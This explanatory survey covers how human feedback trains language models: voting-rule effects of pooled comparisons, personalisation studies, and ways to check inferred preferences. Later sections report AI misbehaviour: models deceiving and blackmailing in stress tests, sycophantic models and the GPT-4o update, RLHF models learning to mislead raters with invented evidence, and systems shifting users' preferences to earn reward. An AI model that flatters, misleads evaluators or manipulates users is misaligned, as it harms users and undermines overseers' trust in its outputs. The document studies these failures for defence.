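OpenAI's InstructGPT, from March 2022, set the pattern that many descriptions of RLHF still follow. Developers train a model to imitate human demonstrations, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and then run reinforcement learning against the reward model. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how far developers have since moved from that pattern.

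By July 2024, Meta was using a reward model for Llama 3 only to filter sampled replies. It trained Llama 3 to imitate the selected replies, then ran DPO. In November of that year, the open Tülu 3 recipe added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. DeepSeek made this method central to training with R1 in January 2025. In 2026, several developers have trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. To combine them, a single student model writes its own replies, and training moves its probabilities for each word fragment towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use ten or more specialists, though other recent models don't use this method. Human comparisons can still shape a specialist, but they no longer have to influence the final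 model through a single reward model.

Some comparisons don't come from people. A program can make them when the task has a checkable requirement. Lambert's example is to ask a model to describe the ocean in lowercase, then ask again without that condition. The first answer becomes the chosen reply to the lowercase request, and the second becomes the rejected one. For qualities that are harder to check, another language model can compare two replies, often against written principles. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. When a model judges by such a document, whoever wrote it has more influence than any single annotator.

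People remain useful for judging questions that have no right answer to check, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. They also write prompts and difficult tasks, and compare finished models. Arena, a company that grew out of a public website for such comparisons, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launching a paid testing service.

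Companies publish little about how they use feedback to train the leading models. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest ones is unknown. As of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of such data. Cost is one obstacle for smaller teams. A modest contract of about $500,000 might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, with much of the early data unusable. Default contract terms also often forbid publishing the data. OpenAI released its instructions to InstructGPT's annotators but later took them down. Outsiders can read a company's stated principles and test its chatbot, but they can't trace how those principles shaped the chatbot's behavior.

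### What pretraining already teaches

Before any of these steps, a language model learns to predict vast amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports the view that models learn a great deal about human values from this stage alone. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he considered current methods good enough, says that pretraining produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining. Written principles also depend on pretraining, since a model can't follow an instruction to be harmless unless it can tell what is harmless.

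This makes one old worry much less serious. Feedback can make a chatbot more likely to show some of the behaviour it has already learned, so it doesn't have to teach the model from scratch that people dislike insults or that coffee damages laptops.

But a model that knows what people value won't necessarily act on it. A con artist may understand his victims' wishes very well. The same article notes that models have blackmailed, deceived and cheated in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which is hard to explain as ignorance of ordinary morality. Those tests show what models can do under pressure but don't measure how often they do it in normal use. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, add that today's successes involve systems people can still supervise and may not carry over to much more capable ones.

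General knowledge of human values is also different from knowing what particular people want. A model can learn from books that some people hurry and others are careful, but not that this coffee owner has a θ of 0.25 or which route a robot should take when its owners disagree.

### One score for people who disagree

Suppose the manufacturer of the coffee robot asks 100 owners about the three routes. Sixty rank them A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. The manufacturer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, and nobody answers wrongly.

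| Comparison | Share who choose the first route | What the pooled Bradley–Terry model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both B and C by majority vote, but B has the highest average win rate, 70% (40% against A and 100% against C). A averages 60% and C averages 20%. The pooled model ranks B first and wrongly predicts that most owners prefer B to A.

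The average win rate is a form of the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option points for every option ranked below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons implicitly ranks options by their Borda count. B is a reasonable choice for the robots, since nobody puts it last. The problem is that the manufacturer chose a voting rule when it chose a loss function, perhaps without realizing it.

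As with the snacks, the result also depends on which pairs people compare. If more than half of the questions are about A and B, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs, a model trained on the same 100 owners' answers ranks A first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has the same weakness. In one of its examples, doubling how often a third reply appears, from 2% to 4% of the sample, reverses the order of the other two. In RLHF, how often each kind of reply appears depends on the model that wrote the replies, not on what people want.

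Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for everyone should instead maximise the average reward across people, which takes into account how much each person gains or loses. If the sixty owners have θ = 0.25 and the forty have θ = 1.5, average utility is −3.75 for B and −4.25 for A. If θ is 0 for the sixty and 1.05 for the forty, the rankings are unchanged, but A now has the higher average (−3.26, against −3.42 for B). Error-free comparisons between these routes could not distinguish the two cases, however many were collected.

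In their example about summaries, one type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. The pooled model still ranks medium first, because under the Bradley–Terry response model medium summaries win just over half of their comparisons with each of the others. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that standard pooling gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a different way to combine answers.

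Averaging rewards across people can give some of them more weight than others, because a Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference from how consistently a person chooses. If two people care equally about an outcome but one is tired and chooses less consistently, the model will treat that person's preference as weaker, and it will count for less in the average. Giving everyone equal weight therefore requires a way to compare strength of preference between people, which pairwise choices alone don't provide.

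### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of a group. A 2024 position paper led by Vincent Conitzer, with Lambert as a co-author, argues that this theory should guide how developers combine diverse feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests bringing several established voting rules into DPO. The table applies three of these rules, along with the Borda count and a fairness rule, to the 100 owners.

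| Rule | Route for the 100 owners | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet: choose the option that beats every other by majority | A | There may be no such option |
| Copeland: choose the option with the most majority wins | A | A narrow win counts as much as a unanimous one |
| Maximal lottery: choose at random, with odds that no other option or lottery beats on average | A | May require real randomness |
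| Borda: choose the highest average win rate | B | Depends on which other options are present |
| Minimax regret: make the worst-off group's loss as small as possible | B, if θ is 0.25 and 1.5 | Needs each group's utilities |

The snack cycle has no Condorcet winner, and its maximal lottery is the Nash policy, which serves each snack equally often.

No rule avoids every drawback. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, giving no one person total control, and ranking any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Borda fails the last condition. If route C closes, the winner switches from B to A even though nobody's opinion of A and B has changed. Majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.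 A developer must therefore decide which failure matters least for the task, and it seems better to do so openly than to use Borda just because it is built into the training software.

The minimax rule suits a developer whose main concern is leaving a minority badly served. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) tested a version of the rule on simulated annotators based on polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The worst-off group's regret was 1.73 with their method and 3.18 with ordinary DPO. The worst-off group was from the same country in both cases, so the method reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

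### Finding the hidden groups

A developer has to find a group before protecting it, but a 50–50 split on every pair can come either from random answers or from two opposed groups, such as the owners who rank the routes A, B, C and those who rank them C, B, A. Chidambaram and colleagues use this kind of symmetry to prove that one pairwise choice per person can't identify the mix of preferences in a population, however many people take part.

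Asking each person to pick the best of three options can distinguish the two groups of owners from people answering at random. The owners would never pick B, while people answering at random would pick it a third of the time. The general proof assumes that utility is linear in known features and that the options vary enough. Another solution is to ask each person many different pairwise questions, but the number needed grows with the number of weights in that person's utility function.

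Chidambaram and colleagues also built a method that alternates between estimating which type each person belongs to and training a separate model for each type. They tested it on simulated people, including two groups with exactly opposite personalities. The best models predicted those groups' preferences 58% of the time with three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% with pairs. Models trained with the groups already labelled reached 76% and 77%. The extra option helped, but much less than knowing each person's group. For a third group without an opposite, predictions were slightly better with pairs.

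A 50–50 split can also mean that people may be indifferent or unable to choose, but the form makes them pick anyway. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that two additions to a survey can separate the three explanations. The first is asking some people the same question twice. If answers from two different people disagree 50% of the time, but two answers from the same person disagree only 10% of the time, most of the disagreement is lasting. If both figures are 50%, people have no stable leaning on that question. The second is letting some people decline to choose, which shows how many had no preference to report.

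A developer should respond to random errors by collecting more answers, to lasting disagreement by using several models or seeking a fair compromise, and to frequent refusals by asking a better question. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, only using repeated questions and refusals together reliably picked the right response. They haven't tested this on people, and a real annotator may remember her first answer and repeat it, which would make a passing preference look settled. Leaving some time between the two questions should help.

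The easiest precaution is to record which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that no one can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, but that even pairing each comparison with another from the same annotator allows an approximate correction to DPO. They also find that a direct method like DPO can be exact if every type of person gives feedback on each pair, but only by discarding all the pairs on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type makes use of those pairs but takes more computation and storage. Many public datasets, including some of the best known, don't have lasting identifiers for annotators, so nobody can apply these corrections to them.

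### Training on one person's data

A system that knows who is using it can try to avoid pooling people's feedback altogether. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries who returned after two years. Each person talked to four versions of Llama 3.1, a small open model, without knowing which was which.

The first of the four versions was the standard model, and the second was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third, personalised version used the same ratings but also learned ten "soft tokens" for each person, which are lists of numbers placed in front of the person's prompt as if they were words. Each person's tokens mix a shared set of components, so the system can apply what it learns from one person to others with similar tastes. The fourth version had no extra training and instead received a written description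 of the user, based on either their demographics or a summary of their earlier conversations and ratings.

| Version | Favourite after one reply | Rating after a conversation, compared with the standard model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | **31.8%** | **+5.78** |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.61 |

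Pooled training produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Using each person's own data added 1.46 points, a statistically significant gain, but the resulting lead was borderline significant in first choices and not significant in final rankings. Personal data therefore probably helped a little, but much less than training on other people's preferences.

Longer replies accounted for some of the improvement. The first replies from both trained versions averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the standard model, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 1.6. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the personalised version still beat the standard model on every measure, while the pooled version's lead shrank more. The individual data may therefore reflect more than a preference for longer replies. Both trained versions also gave more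 flattering replies, a problem that high ratings can hide.

The written descriptions did badly largely because they led to shorter replies, averaging 262 characters. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and didn't optimise the prompts, so this result is weak evidence of how well leading assistants use what they remember about a user.

The comparison between personal and pooled training is fairer, but it may understate what personal data can do. The pooled version had learned from the same participants, so it may have been partly adapted to them if they returned to similar topics. Each person had also supplied only a few conversations. The average gain can also be small even when a few people gain a lot. With θ at 0.25 and 1.5, giving each coffee owner her favourite route instead of B saves 0.3 on average, but the sixty who prefer A save 0.5 each and the other forty save nothing.

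Simulated users would have been a poor substitute for the participants in this experiment. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. It also ranked the pooled version above the personalised one, reversing the small difference the study was designed to measure.

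Participants were more comfortable with personalisation based on what they had deliberately told a system than on what it had inferred about them. On a scale of 0 to 100, methods such as stated preferences and ratings received an average acceptability score of 74, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits. Even when people consent to personalisation, some behaviour should probably stay the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues give the example of shared standards of truth and safety. To set these, a developer still has to combine the views of people who disagree.

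## Checking the result and recognising failure

Preference elicitation produces an estimate of a person's preferences even if she answered at random or the formula leaves out what she cares about most. Designers can check the estimate by using it to predict new choices, repeating old questions, letting her try the resulting behaviour, estimating her regret, and asking whether she agrees with what the system inferred. An estimate can pass some of these checks and fail others.

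### Predicting new choices

The quickest check is to leave out some of a person's answers when fitting the estimate, then see how many of those answers the estimate predicts, as the heart study did. The score needs a baseline for comparison, because guessing gets half of two-way choices right, and in PRISM a model that treated everyone alike did almost as well as a personal one.

The score also depends on which questions the designer holds out. Suppose the coffee owner has θ = 3 and the robot's estimate is 1.5. The robot correctly predicts that she prefers B to A and C to A, but is wrong about which of B and C she prefers. It gets two of the three comparisons right and still takes the wrong route every morning. Adding easy comparisons, such as B against a 30 m route, would raise its score without improving its deliveries.

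Many questions in an adaptive interview are close calls, so testing the system on them can understate how well it predicts the person's other answers. Random questions, or pairs taken from decisions the system will face, give a fairer score. But even a fair test shows only that the system can predict the person's answers. If the screen layout swayed the answers used for fitting, it probably swayed the held-out answers too.

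### Repeating earlier questions

No system can predict every answer of someone who doesn't always repeat her own. Suppose she gives the same answer 85% of the time when a two-way question comes up again. Assume that she has a settled view, that each answer matches it with probability *p*, and that her errors on the two occasions are independent. Her answers agree if both match her view or both miss it:

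*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.85, so *p* ≈ 0.92.

A system that always matched her settled view would therefore predict only about 92% of her answers. A system that predicts 80% of her answers matches her settled view about 86% of the time, if its errors are unrelated to hers.

The cap is lower if her errors are concentrated in a few hard questions. Someone who answers 70% of questions consistently and the other 30% at random also repeats herself 85% of the time, but no system could predict more than 85% of her answers on average.

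It helps to leave time between the two questions and swap which side of the screen each option appears on. Even then, repetition can't reveal a consistent mistake, such as misreading the map the same way each time.

### Trying the behaviour blind

In each of ten trials, the coffee owner could watch two deliveries in random order, one using the robot's estimate of θ and the other using a default, without knowing which is which. If she prefers the personalised delivery in eight trials, luck is still a plausible explanation, since choosing at random would favour it at least eight times in 5.5% of cases. For at least nine times, the probability is 1.1%.

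The default has to be a strong baseline, such as the population average, which CAPE's questions improved on only slightly. Hiding which version is which also matters, because people seem to check a recommendation less carefully when an assistant has asked for their views on it.

A blind trial can miss consequences that appear only after it ends. An owner who has watched ten drinks being carried safely past her laptop may underestimate the chance of a spill.

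### Estimating regret

Counting wins in a blind trial doesn't measure how much the person gains or loses, but the robot can estimate this by averaging regret over its posterior. The robot can learn more about its owner and still have less reason to be confident in its route. Before any questions, the expected regret of route B is 0.5. After the owner picks B over A (with β = 1), it rises to 0.56, because θ = 3 has become more likely and an owner with that value would be better off with C.

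This estimate depends on the coffee formula. If the owner also minds when the robot blocks the printer, her real regret could be much larger. A designer can get a figure that doesn't rely on the formula by letting her choose the route on a few days, then asking how much longer her route would have to be before she preferred the robot's. If she answers 80 cm, her regret under the robot's route would have been roughly equal to 80 cm of extra distance. This method takes more of her time, and it works only if she understands the routes well enough to choose.

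### Asking whether she agrees

The system can also tell the person what it has inferred, for example that she would accept one extra metre to spare the laptop one second. Unlike the other four checks, this one lets her disown her choices. She may reject the inference even if it fits all her answers, perhaps because she was in a hurry when she gave them.

It is easy to get people to approve a summary of their preferences, because they may not think of the exceptions to a rule, as in CLIPR's cold drinks example. Psychologists have also known since the 1940s that people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate. A harder test is to show a person two summaries, one written for someone else, and ask which is theirs. The designer can also show them what their summary implies in an unusual case.

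### The same kidney questions in ten sessions

The earlier doubts about adaptive questioning come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, leaving out anyone who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

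People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone judged the same way. They gave a different answer 10–14% of the time on the four pairs that divided participants, though the paper's abstract says 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

How often someone departs from her usual answer and how often she repeats an answer are measured differently, so a 14% departure rate doesn't imply an 86% repeat rate. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, but only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of sessions agree, or 64%. The repeat rate in the 85% calculation is the share of pairs that agree.

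Misclicks and haste don't seem to explain most of the changed answers. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice or go back, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, with a median of 8 s instead of 6 s. Changes were more common when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, and those are also the most informative questions.

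Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The method partly explains this small difference, which the researchers find surprising. They fitted each single-session model to about 60 answers, but the models they used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise. When the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error, models from different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time.

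### Changing one's mind or answering inconsistently

A consistency score can't distinguish a change of mind from noise. Over ten sessions, the answers AAAAABBBBB and ABBABAABBA get the same score, but only the first looks like a change of mind.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish moral change from noise in a larger study, with 404 people who completed three to five valid sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers split people at the median, once by how consistent their answers were and once by how well the models fitted to their separate sessions agreed.

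The 147 people who were stable on both measures came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and kept changing how much each one counted. Either pattern could be real or accidental. People who simplify may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

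Steady noise in a person's answers makes a trained model's predictions worse from the start, while a change of mind makes them worse over time. The least stable group showed signs of both. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in this group than in the most stable one. This is partly true by definition, because inconsistent answers are hard to predict. More informatively, the group's error rate rose with the number of questions asked since training, and the rise was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. This suggests that some people's preferences had changed, although increasing tiredness would produce the same pattern.

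The remedies conflict. Suppose each of the coffee owner's answers matches her current view 80% of the time. If her view is stable, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time, so relying on only the latest answer would waste data. If she changed her mind after the third answer, the majority still reflects her old view 65% of the time, and the recent answers deserve more weight. Designers therefore need to know why the answers changed before they choose a method. They should also be careful applying these figures to other settings, because the participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices over days. About two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions.

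### When people reward flattery

Ratings can be consistent and easy to predict and still be a bad guide to what helps the person giving them. In 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and co-authors published a study in *Science* on how 11 language models respond to people's personal conflicts. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the test included 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a signature.

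The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who received either flattering or more critical replies. Some participants read about an invented conflict, while others discussed one of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

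People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the flattering model again. They also judged both kinds of AI equally objective, Stanford reports, possibly because the models used neutral, academic language and seldom told users outright that they were right. Neither telling people that an AI had written the reply nor giving the reply a machine-like tone protected them.

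This is good evidence that a reply can earn a better rating while making someone less willing to repair a relationship. It doesn't show how much training on such ratings would change a model's behaviour. All the participants were English speakers in the United States, and Reddit users are not an authority on who was wrong. The Decoder also notes that the study had no truly neutral replies for comparison, so some of the gap in apologies may come from critical replies making people more apologetic.

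### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

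A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 3 on the main signal and 1 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while the flattering reply scores 2 and 4. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 2.6 to 2.4, but at 30% the flattering reply wins by the same margin.

Before OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead because the user trials were favourable. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added tests for flattery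 and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user trials look good.

The trials resembled the coffee owner's comparison with a default, and they couldn't catch the fault because people may enjoy flattery. It is uncertain how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for an update trained without those ratings.

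Thumbs ratings are still useful for finding problems, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. To test for flattery, a designer can describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each person's side. If it tells both people that they are right, the designer should not use the ratings to decide whether to release it. The designer can also ask users to rate the advice again after they have acted on it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that users at first rated some problematic ones positively.

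### Faults that people cannot see

Sometimes people try to judge honestly but can't see what they are judging. In the 2017 work on learning from people's comparisons of pairs of clips, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, where it appeared to the viewer to be grasping the object.

Language models can produce the same problem in writing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and co-authors used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct, and people accepted more of the wrong ones. A designer who looked only at the approval ratings would have concluded that the models had improved. In fact, the models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and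 to write programs whose mistakes were harder to find. The models were small by today's standards, and people with more time would have caught more errors.

More ratings don't solve this. Suppose a confident wrong answer gets 8 out of 10 from people who miss the mistake and 2 from those who spot it, while an honest "I'm not sure" gets 5. The wrong answer has the higher average unless at least half of the raters spot the mistake. If only 40% do, collecting a million ratings makes the designer more certain that the wrong answer is better.

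Later evidence suggests that people can miss failures even when the task isn't difficult. Participants in the *Science* study judged flattering and critical AI equally objective, although noticing that a reply ignored the other person's side required no specialist knowledge. In the 2026 experiment with everyday decisions, many people accepted a recommendation that broke a requirement they knew about.

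A designer can measure how often raters miss faults by adding replies with known faults to the ones they rate and counting how many faults they report. These planted faults are limited to the kinds that someone has already thought of. The designer can also give some raters more time, a fact-checking tool or help from an expert. If their verdicts differ from the quick ones, the quick ratings are measuring how good a reply looks.

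### When the system changes what people want

A conversation can also change the person who rates it. People who received flattering replies in the *Science* study became more convinced that they were in the right, so they might judge later advice differently. Micah Carroll and co-authors proposed a formal model of such changes in 2024. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) explains that this model treats a person's reward function as part of the state of the world, which the system's actions can alter. A system can then earn more reward by changing the person instead of serving her better.

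Suppose the coffee owner has θ = 1, and the robot takes route A every day until she gets used to it and her θ falls to 0.25. Route A is worse than route B by her original preferences (−5 against −4) but better by her new ones (−2.75 against −3.25). Both sets of preferences are hers, so asking her again won't settle which set the robot should have followed.

Carroll and co-authors argue that existing methods implicitly choose between such preferences. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences a person had early on, RLHF favours her judgement after the interaction, and recommenders that maximise engagement favour her preferences in the moment. A robot that learns only from the owner's later ratings therefore has an incentive to wear her down. A cautious rule is to accept a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences. Doing nothing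 always passes that test, but few other policies might in practice.

Kanwal and Tran propose letting a system pursue a person's well-being within five limits:

- It should not set her short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- She should still endorse the outcome when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible.
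- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third limit sets a maximum for the distance at each moment between her average preferences with the system and with the baseline, and another for the total of those distances. If θ would have stayed at 1 with the baseline but falls to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 over three weeks with the system, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their total is 0.6. Because this limit uses averages, it would miss the influence of a chatbot with an even chance of making someone much more cautious or much less cautious, since the two possibilities cancel out. The second limit is also weak by itself, because someone who has been successfully manipulated looks back with the preferences that the system gave her.

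One objection is that all advice influences people. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking changes what the patient wants. Even wording can have an effect, since patients may favour a treatment more when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate. Kanwal and Tran agree that influence is unavoidable and often good. The objection is a good reason not to ban all influence, but it doesn't make every kind acceptable. Telling the coffee owner that her laptop is waterproof gives her a reason she can check, whereas driving past it until she stops noticing does not.

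Choosing the baseline is harder. For a system that teaches, it might be a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They also don't specify how large the limits should be, and they haven't tested the proposal on a working system. For now, the proposal is more useful as a list of effects to measure than as a design.

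Designers can measure a system's influence by randomly assigning some people to stop using it for a while and asking everyone the same questions before and after. In one study that Kanwal and Tran cite, people who left Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. A trial like this can show that a system changes people. Whether they are better off is a separate judgement, which they can make properly only if they know what influenced them.

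### Symptoms, causes and tests

The same symptom can have more than one cause, so a designer should run the test before choosing a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions for familiar alternatives, bad ones for new kinds | A missing feature or too rigid a formula | Offer alternatives that separate the features, and ask for reasons |
| Accuracy stops improving as answers accumulate | Inconsistent answers or a wrong response model | Repeat questions, and compare accuracy with the cap |
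| Errors grow with time since training | A change of mind or growing tiredness | Repeat old questions after a rest, and ask what changed |
| Accurate predictions but no win over the default | A default that already suits the person, or test questions that were too easy | Compare the two only where they behave differently |
| The person approves the summary but rejects decisions based on it | A vague or overgeneral summary | Show unusual cases, or ask her to pick her summary from two |
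| Ratings rise while later outcomes get worse | Flattery or over-optimisation | Present both sides of a quarrel, and ask for ratings again later |
| Raters seldom report faults that experts find | Too little time, information or skill | Plant known faults, and give some raters more help |
| Users' views move towards what the system favours | Persuasion, learning or a wider change in opinion | Compare them with randomly chosen people who go without the system |
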